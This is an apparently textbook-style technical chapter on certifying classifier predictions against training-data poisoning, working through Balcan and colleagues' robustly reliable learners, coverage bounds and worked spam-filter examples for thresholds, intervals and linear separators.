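Balcan and colleagues adapted the agreement rule to this setting. An attacker has altered at most b = ηm of the m examples in the pool, and may have changed the items as well as their labels. The learner goes through the pool in order. It buys an item's label if any two hypotheses that each make at most b mistakes on the labels bought so far disagree about the item, and otherwise moves on. After the last item, it applies the agreement rule to the hypotheses that make at most b mistakes on all the labels it bought.

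The certificates are still correct because the learner never discards the true function, which makes at most b mistakes on the whole pool and so at most b on any part of it. The learner also requests the label of every item on which a remaining hypothesis differs from the true function. This let Balcan and colleagues prove that the region the learner certifies under every permitted attack is as large as if it had requested all the labels.

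On a particular pool, however, it may certify less. Suppose the attacker used three changes to falsify the labels of items that the learner skipped. If the learner had bought those labels, each would have counted as a mistake for every remaining hypothesis. Some hypotheses would then have exceeded b mistakes, and the learner could have discarded them.

Gelbhart and El-Yaniv point out that a learner can buy the label of any point on which it would otherwise abstain. In their setting, which has no attacker, they proved that abstentions quickly become rare in the same problems where active learning needs exponentially fewer labels, namely those with a small disagreement coefficient θ. For a given r, consider the hypotheses that differ from the true one on at most a fraction r of items. The coefficient θ is the share of items on which at least two of these hypotheses disagree, divided by r, at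 whichever r makes this ratio largest. For thresholds with evenly spread scores, θ is 2, because the threshold can move by r in either direction.

If the clean pool is a random sample, the number of labels the learner buys is, with high probability, at most of order

θηm + θd,

up to logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension. Balcan and colleagues define θ here using only values of r above 4η.

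Suppose a pool has 100,000 messages in random order with evenly spread scores, the budget is 100 altered messages (0.1%), and the attacker has changed nothing. The learner buys every label at first. Later, it buys a label only if fewer than 101 earlier messages lie between the new one and the boundary. After t messages, the chance of this is about 202/t. Summing these chances gives about 1,450 labels, less than 1.5% of the pool. With a budget of 5%, the same calculation gives about 33,000 labels, or a third of the pool.

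The saving is smaller when the attacker's budget is larger, because the attacker may be able to foresee which labels the learner will buy. The learner follows a fixed rule, so an attacker who knows the pool can work out its first purchases and falsify those labels. With a budget of 100, the attacker could falsify the first 100 labels, so a learner whose certificates are certain to hold needs more than 100. If η stays constant as the pool grows, the number of labels needed therefore grows in proportion to the pool.

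A learner can remove this limit by making random choices that the attacker cannot predict. Balcan and colleagues' second method draws items at random from the pool and passes them to an existing active-learning algorithm that tolerates noise. An attacker who cannot predict the draw can corrupt only about a fraction η of the items drawn, as with the random subsets of Gao and colleagues.

With high probability, the algorithm returns a hypothesis ĥ with an error of at most η + ε on the altered pool, where ε is an accuracy the owner chooses. The true function has an error of at most η on the same pool, so it differs from ĥ on at most a fraction 2η + ε of the items. The learner considers every hypothesis within that distance of ĥ and predicts where they all agree. This step requires no more labels, because the learner can use unlabelled items to measure how often two hypotheses differ.

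The number of labels is of order θd(1 + η/ε)², up to logarithmic factors, and does not depend on the size of the pool, though the pool must be large enough for the chosen accuracy. At the smallest sufficient size, the two methods need about the same number of labels, so the random method saves labels only when the pool is larger.

The random method guarantees less coverage than the first method. The first method certifies every point on which all hypotheses within 2η of the true one agree. The random method's guarantee covers only the points on which all hypotheses within 5η + 2ε of the true one agree. For evenly spread thresholds with η and ε both equal to 0.1%, the first method may abstain on about 0.4% of messages and the random method on up to 1.4%. There is also a probability of at most δ that an unlucky draw makes some of the random method's certificates false.

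## How much coverage a correctness certificate costs

An attacker within the budget can make the learner abstain but cannot make it certify a wrong label. An abstention may be almost as useful as an error to someone who wants a rival's bid stuck in a review queue. The owner of the filter therefore needs to know the size of the robustly reliable region, where the learner still certifies its predictions after any permitted attack. Balcan and colleagues determined its exact size.

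### Which points survive every attack

Let the distance between two hypotheses be the share of the m clean training items that they label differently. Under the agreement rule, the robustly reliable region at budget η consists of the points on which every hypothesis within distance 2η of the true function h* gives the same label:

robustly reliable region = Agree(B(h*, 2η)).

Here B(h*, 2η) is the set of hypotheses within distance 2η of h*, and Agree is the region where all of them make the same prediction. Balcan and colleagues proved this in two parts.

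The first half shows that the learner certifies all these points. Suppose the attacker alters at most ηm examples of the clean sample S and produces S′. The learner keeps the hypotheses that make at most ηm mistakes on S′. Each of them makes at most 2ηm mistakes on S, because undoing the attack changes at most ηm examples. Since h* labels all of S correctly, a mistake on S is also a disagreement with h*, so every hypothesis the learner keeps is within distance 2η of h*. If all the hypotheses within that distance agree about a point x, then so do the ones the learner keeps, and it certifies x.

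The second half shows that no strongly robustly reliable learner can certify any other point x against every attack. Suppose a hypothesis h′ is within distance 2η of h* but labels x differently. The two differ on at most 2ηm training items. The attacker relabels half of these items as h′ would label them. The resulting sample is at most ηm labels away from both the sample h* would have produced and the one h′ would have produced. The learner sees the same data whether h* or h′ is the true function, so any label it certified for x at budget η would be wrong in one of the two cases.

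In the sample of 100 messages, with scores from 0.5 to 99.5 and a true threshold of 50, a learner trained on clean data certifies a new message at 58 as spam with a budget of 7. An attacker can remove this certificate with only four false labels. Eight spam messages lie between the threshold and the new message, and the attacker relabels the four nearest the new message, from 54.5 to 57.5, as legitimate. The best threshold that labels the new message spam now makes four mistakes, and so does the best one that labels it legitimate, so the learner has to abstain at every budget.

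The attacker changed only labels, so an owner who stops attackers from tampering with the messages but not the labels gains no guaranteed coverage.

An attacker can also cause an abstention with far fewer changes than a certified error requires. If the owner requires a budget of 5, the attacker needs at least six changes to get a wrong label certified. But three false labels are enough to block the certificate for the message at 58, because the best threshold that labels it legitimate then makes only five mistakes. One false label is enough for a message at 56, which has six spam messages between it and the boundary.

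### The cost for thresholds

Suppose the owner requires protection against five altered examples, and new messages have the same 100 scores as the training messages, each equally often. Each score on which the learner abstains then lowers coverage by one percentage point.

| What the attacker does | Scores without a certificate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.5 to 54.5 | 90% |
| Relabels the five legitimate messages nearest the boundary as spam | 40.5 to 49.5 | 90% |
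| Replaces those five messages with copies of the one at 0.5 | 40.5 to 54.5 | 85% |
| Chooses a new attack for each test message | 40.5 to 59.5 | 80% |

On clean data, the learner abstains on the ten scores nearest the boundary, as before.

Relabelling the five nearest legitimate messages moves this band without widening it. Thresholds just above 40 now make only five mistakes, so the learner keeps them. The true threshold also makes five mistakes, and any threshold that mislabels a spam message on the other side makes at least six. No set of five false labels can remove more than ten scores from coverage at once, because each false label that reduces the mistakes made by thresholds on one side of the boundary adds a mistake for those on the other.

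Replacement avoids this limit. When the attacker replaces the five messages with copies of one far from the boundary, thresholds just above 40 again make only five mistakes, but thresholds on the other side make no new ones. The learner loses ten scores below the boundary and five above it. It cannot lose more than 15 in any attack, because it loses at most five on each side plus one for each example the attacker removes. Every label in this poisoned sample is correct and the true threshold fits it perfectly, so the owner would see no training errors.

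The theorem gives the figure of 80%. A threshold within distance 10% of the true one can differ from it on up to ten messages on either side, so an attacker who knows the test message can block the certificate at any of 20 scores. The 80% figure applies when the attacker can adapt to each message, for instance because the filter retrains often. If the attacker must commit to one poisoned training set for all test messages, coverage is at least 85%.

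### Attackers with fewer options

If attackers can only add examples, the radius is b examples instead of 2b. Blum and Saless proved that the best possible region is then the set of points that get the same label from every hypothesis with at most b mistakes on the clean sample. Added examples cannot reduce the number of mistakes a hypothesis makes, so the learner never keeps a hypothesis it would have discarded on clean data.

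An attacker who wants abstentions therefore does best by adding nothing. In the threshold example, the learner abstains on ten scores because it cannot rule out that five of the examples are false. If the attacker adds five messages with a score of 50.2 and the false label "legitimate", the true threshold makes five mistakes, and every lower threshold that mislabels a legitimate message makes at least six. The learner then abstains only on the five scores from 50.5 to 54.5, so the attack raises coverage from 90% to 95%.

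An attacker who can only delete examples also has a radius of b, provided the owner knows the attacker is limited to deletion. The true function fits whatever examples remain, so the learner can discard every hypothesis that makes a mistake on them. To prevent the learner from discarding a rival hypothesis, the attacker has to delete every example that hypothesis gets wrong, and can delete at most b. Targeted deletions can reach ten scores in the threshold example.

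Clean-label additions don't reduce coverage, because the learner can again keep only the hypotheses that fit every example, and extra correct examples can only reduce their number. Not every abstention rule has this property. For one of their data-stream learners, Edelman and Goel had to limit the number of "attackable" examples, those on which some set of correctly labelled additions would make the learner abstain.

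Malicious noise reduces coverage slightly more than addition does. Suppose another hypothesis differs from the true function on a share r of items. The attacker controls a random fraction η of the sample, so true examples of the disputed items make up about (1 − η)r of it. To make the two hypotheses indistinguishable, the attacker must match these with an equal number of false examples, which is possible if r is at most η/(1 − η). Balcan and colleagues proved that a learner can reliably certify only points on which all hypotheses within about this distance of the true function agree. With η = 5%, the distance is 5.3%, so a learner using thresholds on evenly spread scores cannot certify about 10.5% of messages, compared with 20% under targeted replacement.

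### From one sample to all future messages

The theorem measures the distance between two hypotheses on the clean training sample, but the owner wants to know about future messages. If the sample is large enough, that distance is close to the share of all items that the two hypotheses label differently. When distance means this share, the robustly reliable region contains, with probability at least 1 − δ, every point on which all hypotheses within 2η + ε of h* agree. With the same probability, it contains no point outside the agreement region for radius 2η − ε. For a class of VC dimension d, a sample of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² is enough for each claim.

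For the first claim, Balcan and colleagues also give a sample size of order

(η + ε)(d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

which is far smaller when the budget is small. If η and ε are both 0.1%, the factor in front of the bracket is 2,000, whereas 1/ε² is a million.

The disagreement coefficient θ turns this into a bound on coverage. By definition, the hypotheses within distance r of h* disagree on at most a share θr of items, so

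lost coverage ≤ θ(2η + ε).

For evenly spread thresholds, where θ is 2, a learner with a budget η of 1% and an ε of 0.1% abstains on at most 4.2% of messages. More data reduces ε but not 2η, so this bound never falls below 4% if the attacker's share stays at 1%. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (Hanneke, 2011) gives θ for several other classes, including linear separators through the centre of a sphere with uniformly distributed data, where θ grows with the square root of the dimension.

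Gelbhart and El-Yaniv showed that a small θ makes abstentions rare on clean data, and they also proved a converse. If a learner's abstention rate falls as 1/m, up to logarithmic factors, then θ grows at most logarithmically as the radius shrinks. A class that performs this well without an attacker therefore loses coverage roughly in proportion to the attacker's budget.

An owner might hope to gain coverage by accepting a small chance of false certificates. Balcan and colleagues showed that this gains very little. For any (1 − γ)-probably robustly reliable learner and a large enough sample,

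average guaranteed coverage ≤ P(Agree(B(h*, 2η − ε))) + 2γ + δ,

where P is the share of all items. The proof uses the same relabelling attack. It compares a sample labelled by h* with the same items labelled by a rival h′. The learner may fail on the first sample with probability γ and on the second with probability γ. With probability at most δ, the two samples differ in more than 2ηm labels, which is too many for the attack. In all other cases, certifying the disputed point would produce a false certificate.

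For thresholds with η = 5%, ε = δ = 0.1% and γ = 1%, this limit is 82.3%, compared with about 80% for a learner whose certificates are certain to hold. The limit applies even if the learner is given the exact distribution of the items.

### How coverage can collapse

Thresholds lose coverage gradually as the budget grows. Intervals can lose all of it at once.

Suppose spam arrives only during one unknown interval of the day, messages are evenly spread over the day, and the attacker can alter 1% of a large sample. The learner can guarantee a certificate only for messages on which the true interval agrees with every interval that differs from it on at most 2% of messages. If the true interval holds 10% of messages, each end can move by 2% in either direction. These shifts affect 8% of messages in total, so coverage is about 92%.

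If the true interval holds 2% of messages or less, coverage is zero. A tiny interval around any message in the day differs from the true one on at most about 2% of messages. The attacker relabels half of the spam as legitimate. The true interval then mislabels at most 1% of the sample, and so does each tiny interval, because it misses only the other half of the spam. The learner keeps all of these intervals, and they disagree on every message, so it has to abstain on everything. This one attack blocks every certificate, so the attacker doesn't need to know the test message, unlike in the threshold example.

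| Share of messages in the true interval | Guaranteed coverage | Share of spam certified |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 60% |
| 5% | 92% | 20% |
| 3% | 93% | 0% |
| 2% | 0% | 0% |

The third row shows why the owner should measure coverage separately for each label. When the interval holds 3% of messages, a rival can exclude any spam message by cutting at most 1.5% of messages off the nearer end. The learner then cannot guarantee a certificate for any spam, yet overall coverage looks high because almost all messages are legitimate.

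The collapse can't be predicted from results on clean data either. With a 2% interval and no attack, the learner certifies 96% of messages at a budget of 1%, because the tiny intervals make twice as many mistakes as the budget allows.

Hanneke gives the disagreement coefficient θ of an interval as the larger of 1/w and 4, where w is the share of items inside the interval. For an interval holding 10% of messages, θ is 10, and the bound guarantees only 80% coverage when the true coverage is 92%. The gap arises because θ is the largest ratio of the disagreement region's size to the radius, taken over all radii, and for this interval that maximum occurs at a radius of about 10%. An owner who can compute the disagreement region at radius 2η directly gets a more accurate figure.

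Blum and Saless studied rules on a line that switch between labels at most c times, with an attacker who can add b examples. If the true rule uses all c switches, a clean sample of order (b + 1)c/ε, up to logarithmic factors, is likely to let the learner guarantee coverage of 1 − ε. The sample must contain at least b + 1 examples in a narrow zone on each side of every true switch. Any hypothesis with at most b mistakes must then switch near each true switch, so it has none left to use elsewhere. The result requires at least ε/(2c) of the items on each side of every switch, which rules out very small intervals.

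If the owner allows for two spam periods in the day and there is only one, the spare switches let a rival classifier place a second period anywhere. *Activized Learning* (2011) describes two ways to do this: putting a tiny interval around a point, or splitting an existing interval with a tiny gap. Either one changes the labels of only a negligible share of items, so coverage is zero even on clean data.

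Coverage can be just as poor for some more practical classes. A decision tree classifies an item by applying a series of tests to its features. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) proves that, without assumptions about the data, θ can be proportional to the number of data points n. The proof uses a case where, for each point, some tree differs from the true tree only at that point. No point can then be certified if even one training example may have been altered.

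In a monotone classifier, raising a feature can only move an item towards one label. For example, a spam filter might combine two suspicion scores and require that a message with higher values of both is at least as likely to be labelled spam. If, in every pair of messages, the one with the higher first score has the lower second score, this rule never applies, and one message's label gives no information about the others. The width of the data is the largest number of items that are mutually incomparable in this way, and *Monotone Classification with Relative Approximations* (2025) shows that θ can be at least as large as the width.

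Predictions can still be mostly right when coverage is zero. Blum and colleagues note that a class with a large disagreement region isn't necessarily easy to attack with correctly labelled examples. When there is no spam, their shortest-interval learner withstands such attacks, but it can't prove that its predictions are right because a short spam period could lie between any two messages it has seen.

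### Estimating coverage from the poisoned sample

The owner cannot compute the robustly reliable region directly, because it depends on the clean sample and the true function. But Balcan and colleagues showed how to find a region guaranteed to lie inside it. The owner takes all the hypotheses that make at most 3ηm mistakes on the received sample S′ and finds the points on which they all agree.

This works because every hypothesis within distance 2η of h* makes at most 2ηm mistakes on the clean sample, and the attack can add at most ηm more. The larger set therefore includes every hypothesis that could prevent a certificate. If all hypotheses in that set give a point the same label, no attack within the budget could have prevented the certificate there.

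In the threshold example, a budget of 5 means allowing 15 mistakes. If nobody has tampered with the sample, the thresholds with at most 15 mistakes disagree on 15 scores on each side of the boundary, so the estimated coverage guarantee is 70%. The true guarantee is 80%. An attack can change the estimate but cannot raise it above the true guarantee. If the attacker moves the five legitimate messages nearest the boundary to a score of 0.5, the estimate falls to 65%. If the attacker instead relabels the five lowest-scoring messages as spam, every threshold near the boundary makes five extra mistakes, and the estimate rises to 80%.

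The calculation needs no new training runs, because the learner has already found the fewest mistakes made by any hypothesis that gives the message the other label. If the certificate has a budget of k examples, that number is k + 1, and the message is safe against every attack with a budget of up to k/3, rounded down. The message at 58 has a certificate with a budget of 7 on the clean sample, so the owner can promise protection against any two changes, although the true figure is 3. Like the certificates, this promise holds only if the attacker stayed within the budget and the true function belongs to the class.

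A second method starts from the hypothesis ĥ with the fewest mistakes on S′ and considers all hypotheses that differ from it on at most a fraction 4η of the items. Since ĥ makes at most ηm mistakes, this set includes every hypothesis with at most 3ηm mistakes. The method guarantees only 60% coverage in the threshold example, but it uses no labels once the owner has ĥ.

### What trusted unlabelled messages add

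Suppose the owner also has recent, unlabelled messages that no attacker has touched. The owner can use them to estimate what share of real traffic falls in the promised region. The training items are a worse guide because the attacker may have added or moved some of them. With 10,000 trusted messages, the estimate is usually within one percentage point of the true share.

Trusted messages can also reveal some replacement attacks. The attack that moved five legitimate messages to 0.5 left no training messages between 44.5 and 50.5. In a much larger sample with the same pattern, a comparison with ordinary traffic would expose this gap. But trusted messages cannot enlarge the guaranteed region by more than the small allowance for false certificates, because the relabelling attack doesn't change the messages themselves.

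Certificates are most useful when the filter's traffic differs from its training data. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) studies such changes for clean training data. It adapts the disagreement coefficient to measure distance between hypotheses on the training distribution and the disagreement region on the new one. Certificates from the agreement rule remain correct after the change, as long as the same true function labels the new messages, but coverage can rise or fall. Suppose the disputed scores run from 40 to 60. If half of the new traffic comes from a source whose scores are all above 100, and the other half is spread evenly as before, the share of disputed messages falls from 20% to 10%. If all the new traffic scores between 40 and 60, the filter certifies nothing.

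### Drawing the coverage curve

Coverage depends on the budget, so a single figure is hard to interpret. The owner can instead plot coverage against the budget. For each trusted message, the learner computes the largest budget it can certify. The height of the curve at budget b is the share of these messages certified for a budget of at least b. Dividing every certified budget by three and rounding down gives a second curve, which shows the coverage the owner can promise under any attack.

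For the 100 training messages, with no tampering and the same 100 scores as test points, the curves run as follows.

| Budget b | Certified on the received sample | Guaranteed under targeted attack | Promised from the received sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| 5 | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| 10 | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| 15 | 70% | 40% | 10% |
| 20 | 60% | 20% | 0% |
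| 25 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The owner should read the curve at the budget they justified from how the data arrive, and also at slightly larger budgets. If the curve slopes gently there, slightly underestimating the attacker reduces coverage only a little. With the interval that holds 10% of messages, guaranteed coverage is about 70% at a budget just below 5% but zero at 5%. An owner who needs 70% coverage and believes the attacker controls 4.5% of the data has almost no room for error. A separate curve for spam would have shown the risk earlier, because it reaches zero at a budget of 2.5%.

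For stability certificates, the owner should instead plot the share of predictions that are both correct and certified for at least b, as Gao and colleagues do. Estimating this share requires trusted test messages with labels, while unlabelled ones are enough for correctness certificates.

Balcan and colleagues suggest using estimates of guaranteed coverage to decide whether a federated learning system is ready for use when an attacker may control some of its machines. If coverage is too low, the owner can secure more machines or collect more data. In the threshold example, reducing the attacker's budget from ten messages to five raises guaranteed coverage from 60% to 80%. Collecting 1,000 evenly spread messages instead of 100 raises it to 98% if the attacker can still alter only five. If the attacker can instead alter 5% of the larger dataset, guaranteed coverage stays at 80%.

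## Linear separators

A linear separator multiplies each of an item's d features by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts one label if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. If x is the list of features and w the list of weights, the total is w·x. The items with w·x = 0 form a flat boundary through the origin. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change any predictions, so w can be scaled to length 1.

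As with any class, a learner facing replacement attacks can guarantee certificates only at points where all separators within distance 2η of the true one agree. For linear separators, we can use simple geometry to find these points and work out how quickly they become rare as d grows.

### A band around the boundary

Suppose items are equally likely to lie in every direction from the origin, as in an isotropic Gaussian distribution. Only an item's direction affects its label. Two separators whose boundaries meet at an angle φ disagree on the two opposite wedges between the boundaries, which contain a share φ/π of all items. If the angle is 18°, for example, they disagree on 10% of items.

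The boundary of a rival within distance r of the true separator can therefore be tilted from the true boundary by an angle of up to πr. A tilt straight towards an item can reach it only if the item is within πr of the true boundary. The items without a guaranteed certificate form a band that extends πr on each side of the true boundary.

With a budget η of 1% and a sampling error ε of 0.1%, r = 2η + ε = 2.1%, and the band extends 3.8° on each side. If every item is scaled to length 1, its component t along w has density proportional to (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2), and the band contains the items with |t| ≤ sin(πr) ≈ 0.066. In nine dimensions the density is (35/32)(1 − t²)³, so the band contains 14.4% of items and coverage is about 86%.

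| Dimension d | Guaranteed coverage from the exact band | From the bound √(2πd)(2η + ε) | From the bound π√d(2η + ε) | Certified if nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 93% | 91% | 98% |
| 9 | 86% | 84% | 80% | 92% |
| 100 | 51% | 47% | 34% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 4% | Nothing | Nothing | 27% |

Balcan and colleagues published the bound with π√d, which follows from Hanneke's limit on the disagreement coefficient. The tighter bound, with √(2πd), comes from Gao and colleagues. Both bounds grow in proportion to the band's width, which assumes that items are as dense at its edges as at its centre. This assumption is nearly true for a thin band, but in 1,000 dimensions both bounds on the lost share exceed 100%.

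The last column shows the results of the agreement rule on an unpoisoned sample, where the learner keeps only separators within about η of the true one. In 1,000 dimensions, targeted attacks can cut coverage from 27% to 4%.

An ε of 0.1% also takes a lot of data. For d = 100, the smaller of the two sample sizes Balcan and colleagues give is about 7.6 million examples, ignoring constant factors.

### Why dimension costs coverage

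In the plane, a boundary can tilt only clockwise or anticlockwise. Rival separators that each differ from the true separator on 2.1% of items therefore differ from it on 4.2% of items in total. With more dimensions, there are more directions in which to tilt. Each rival still differs on only 2.1% of items, but different rivals differ on different items, and an attacker who knows the test item can choose a tilt that changes its predicted label.

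Most items in a high-dimensional space are also close to any boundary. The squares of a unit vector's d components add up to 1, so a typical component has size 1/√d. A typical item is therefore about 19° from the boundary in nine dimensions, 6° in 100 and 2° in 1,000. A band that extends 3.8° on each side of the boundary contains few items in nine dimensions and nearly all of them in 1,000.

The poisoning budget that an owner can tolerate shrinks at the same rate. With a very large sample, guaranteed coverage of 80% is possible for a budget of up to 1.5% in nine dimensions, 0.4% in 100 and 0.13% in 1,000.

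Irrelevant features reduce guaranteed coverage as much as relevant ones. If the owner of a spam filter with 100 features adds 900 irrelevant ones, guaranteed coverage falls from 51% to 4%. The true separator gives the new features zero weight, but coverage falls because the class now includes other separators that use them. An owner with good reason to believe that the true rule uses only a few features should leave out the others before training.

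The shape of the data can matter more than the dimension. Guaranteed coverage is 93% when directions are spread evenly in three dimensions, but it is zero at any budget in the three-dimensional example that Gao and colleagues used against learners that always answer. In that example, the positive items lie on one circle and the negative items on a parallel circle below it. A tilted plane can cut off an arbitrarily short arc around any point on either circle, so every item is in dispute.

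### An efficient learner

The agreement rule relies on ERM, which has no efficient general method for linear separators. Balcan and colleagues found a polynomial-time alternative that needs stronger assumptions about both the data and the attacker.

The analysis assumes that the clean items have an isotropic log-concave distribution. Log-concave means that the logarithm of the density is concave, so the density has a single peak and falls off at least exponentially. Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions over convex shapes are both log-concave. Isotropic means that the average item is at the origin and the variance is 1 in every direction. The attacker uses malicious noise, controlling each example independently with probability η.

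The learner first finds a separator ŵ with low error, using a method that Pranjal Awasthi, Maria-Florina Balcan and Philip Long published in 2017 for attackers without a particular target. The method improves a rough initial separator in rounds:

1. Select the training examples in a band around the current boundary.
2. Give each one a weight between 0 and 1. The total weight must stay close to the number of examples, and the weighted examples must not spread too far in any direction close to the current w.
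3. Among nearby separators, find one with a low weighted hinge loss, a penalty that grows as an example lies further on the wrong side of the boundary.
4. Repeat with a narrower band around the new boundary.

Minimising the hinge loss is much easier than minimising the number of mistakes, but a few false examples placed far out can dominate the total loss. The weights limit their influence. A suitable weighting exists, because a weight of 1 for every clean example and 0 for every false one would satisfy both conditions in step 2. The learner can't identify the false examples, but any weighting that meets the conditions is enough for the proof.

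Each round reduces the error by a constant factor until the band becomes too narrow. The attacker may have put every false example inside the band, so false examples can make up a larger fraction of it as it shrinks. Once the band contains only a few times η of all items, that fraction can be large enough that further rounds stop helping. The final error is at most C₀η for some constant C₀.

### Certifying items with two tests

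Under an isotropic log-concave distribution, two separators that disagree on few items have a small angle between them. The true weights w* are therefore within an angle C₁η of ŵ, for another constant C₁. The learner can certify an item x if every separator within that angle of ŵ gives x the same label.

Let w′ be any such separator. The distance between w′ and ŵ is at most C₁η, so the totals w′·x and ŵ·x differ by at most C₁η times the length of x. If x is shorter than α√d for some number α, the difference is less than C₁αη√d. The learner therefore certifies x if

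length of x < α√d, and |ŵ·x| ≥ C₁αη√d.

The first condition excludes items too far from the origin, where tilting the boundary slightly moves it a long way. The second excludes items too near the boundary. Checking either condition takes a single pass over the item's features and no retraining.

The attacker can influence ŵ but cannot push it more than C₁η from w*. Any item that passes the length test and has |w*·x| of at least 2C₁αη√d therefore keeps its certificate under every permitted attack. The remaining items fall into two groups:

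- The share of items longer than α√d is at most e^(1−α).
- The density of w*·x never exceeds 1, so the share with |w*·x| below 2C₁αη√d is at most 4C₁αη√d.

Choosing α = ln(1/(η√d)) makes the first share at most eη√d. The total loss is then of order η√d, up to a logarithmic factor, with the same dependence on dimension and budget as in the exact band.

The constants are less favourable. For Gaussian data with d = 100 and η = 0.1%, C₁ is π and α is 4.6 if C₀, which the theorem leaves unspecified, is only 1. The length limit is then 46, but a typical item has length 10, so the second test requires a much wider margin than most items need. Guaranteed coverage is about 77%.

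An owner can instead compare |ŵ·x| with C₁η times the item's actual length. This single test follows from the same inequality and certifies every item that passes the two published tests. In the example, it raises guaranteed coverage to about 95%.

### Why the learner cannot use random choices

The original method of Awasthi, Balcan and Long labels only a random selection of the weighted examples in each round. For any given attack, the method is guaranteed to succeed with probability at least 1 − δ. The attacker in their model chooses false examples one by one, without knowing the later examples or random choices.

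A certificate requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the method succeeds against all permitted attacks at once. This is stronger than a guarantee for each poisoned sample separately, and it is needed because an attacker who knows the learner's random choices can look for a sample on which those choices work badly. If the guarantee held only for each sample separately, with δ = 1%, and the attacker could produce thousands of samples, the method might well fail on at least one of them.

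Balcan and colleagues therefore removed the random selection and made the learner use every example in the band. This requires more labels, but the number is still polynomial in d and 1/η. Letting the attacker see the whole sample first causes no difficulty, because the original proof already covers the case where every false example is inside the band.

The proof requires the clean examples to be a random sample. Malicious noise meets this requirement because the attacker controls a random subset of the examples. The theorem does not cover an attacker who chooses which examples to replace, since that attacker could remove the most informative clean ones.

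The efficient learner's certificates also depend on the data having a log-concave distribution. Without this, a small error no longer guarantees a small angle, and the learner may certify wrong labels. The agreement rule's certificates are correct for any distribution of items. Anyone using the efficient learner should check the assumption on trusted unlabelled items.

### How close this is to the limit

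In full, Balcan and colleagues' limit for malicious noise is that, for a (1 − γ)-probably robustly reliable learner, a budget of at most one half and a large enough sample,

average guaranteed coverage ≤ P(Agree(B(h*, η/(1 − η) − ε))) + 2γ + 2δ.

With evenly spread directions and η = 1%, and ignoring the small allowances, the limit is 93% in nine dimensions, 75% in 100 and 32% in 1,000. For replacement, the exact band gave 86%, 51% and 4%. In high dimensions, an attacker who cannot choose which clean examples to remove therefore does much less harm than one who can.

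The agreement rule reaches this limit, apart from sampling error, because it discards every separator further than η/(1 − η) from the true one, whatever false examples the attacker supplies.

The remaining gap is between this rule and the efficient learner, whose uncertified band is wider by a constant factor. In the Gaussian example with a budget of 0.1%, the limit is 97.5%, while the efficient learner guarantees 95% with the single test and an optimistic C₀ of 1. If C₀ were 10, its guarantee would fall to about 53%.

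### The earlier result for evenly spread directions

Gao and colleagues had already studied separators with evenly spread directions. Their learner runs ERM and measures the angle φ between the test item and the learned boundary. Outside a narrow band, it certifies that the prediction is stable for a budget of up to

(φ/2π − ε/2) · m

examples. An item 10° from the boundary, for instance, gets a budget of about 2.7% of the sample when ε is 0.1%. They showed that if the attacker replaces at most a fraction c/√d of the examples, with c = 1/502, about 99% of predictions can be both correct and certified. In 100 dimensions, that is one example in 5,020.

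Balcan and colleagues list three improvements over this result: their certificates guarantee correct labels, their learner runs in polynomial time, and it works for any isotropic log-concave distribution. But Gao and colleagues allow the attacker to choose which examples to replace, and their formula gives each item its own budget, while the polynomial-time learner certifies every item at the same η. Gao and colleagues' proof assumes, however, that the sample represents the true distribution well, which may not be true of a poisoned sample.

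They also showed that the factor 1/√d is unavoidable for learners that always answer with a linear separator and whose error on clean data tends to zero. To attack an item at an angle φ from the boundary, the attacker flips the labels in a wedge of angle 2φ centered on the item. Any separator that still labels the item correctly disagrees with the poisoned labels on at least half of the wedge, so a learner that fits the poisoned data well will mislabel the item. With a budget of 20/√d, which is 2% of the labels in a million dimensions, this attack succeeds on at least 99% of items.

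### When someone alters the test item

An attacker may also change an item after training, as when a spammer rewords a message until the filter lets it through. In *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, Balcan and colleagues study such attacks on learners with clean training data. Whether a certificate remains valid depends on which label the owner wants.

If the owner wants the correct label for the item as received, every certificate remains valid however far the attacker moved the item, because the consistent hypotheses agree on the received item and the true function is one of them. The same holds for poisoned training data, as long as the poisoning is within budget. The attacker can only move items into the disputed band, where the learner abstains.

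If the owner wants the original item's label, the learner needs an extra margin. If the attacker can move an item by at most ρ, the original could be anywhere within ρ of the received item, so all the hypotheses must give the same label to every point in that neighbourhood. The received item's reliability radius is the largest distance for which they do.

Sometimes only one kind of prediction needs this margin. People whose loan applications deserve approval have no reason to disguise them, so a bank can trust a certified refusal without the margin. Approvals still need it because the applications might have been altered.

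For isotropic log-concave data and a clean sample, Balcan and colleagues bound the share of original items that keep their certificates after the attacker moves them by up to ρ:

| What the certificate must guarantee | Coverage is at least |
|---|---|
| The correct label of the received item | 1 − 2ρ − sampling term |
| The original item's label, with a reliability radius of s | 1 − 2(ρ + s) − sampling term |
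| The same, if only one kind of item is worth disguising | 1 − (ρ + s) − sampling term |

The sampling term is of order √d · ε, up to logarithmic factors. The 2ρ arises because the attacker can push items into the disputed band from up to ρ away on either side, and the density across the boundary is at most 1.

To recover the original label after a move of up to ρ, the owner needs s to be at least ρ. Items within 2ρ of the disputed band can then lose their certificates. One ρ accounts for where the received item may have come from, and the other for how far the attacker can push it. The factor of 2 in the poisoning budget arises for a similar reason.

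For Gaussian data and a very large clean sample, ρ = 0.1 lowers coverage by about 8% if the owner wants the label of the received item, and by 16% if the owner wants the label of the original. These figures don't depend on the dimension, because only movement across the boundary matters. But a typical item in d dimensions has length √d, so a distance of 0.1 is a smaller fraction of its length when d is larger. In 100 dimensions, if the attacker can move every item by 10% of the typical length, ρ is 1, and coverage falls to 32% for the received label and 5% for the original one.

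Balcan and colleagues left open how often an attacker who changes both the training data and the test item can force an abstention. The exact band gives an estimate for Gaussian data. With d = 100, η = 1% and ε = 0.1%, guaranteed coverage is 51% when the attacker leaves the test item alone. If the attacker can move the test item by up to 0.1, this falls to about 45% for the received label and 39% for the original label.

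Computing the reliability radius means finding the nearest point on which two consistent separators disagree. Balcan and colleagues formulate this as an optimisation problem for general-purpose solvers. The solver must find the true minimum, because if it stops at a disputed point that is not the nearest, the computed radius is too large and the certificate may be false. A simpler method applies the length and margin tests with both limits tightened by ρ.

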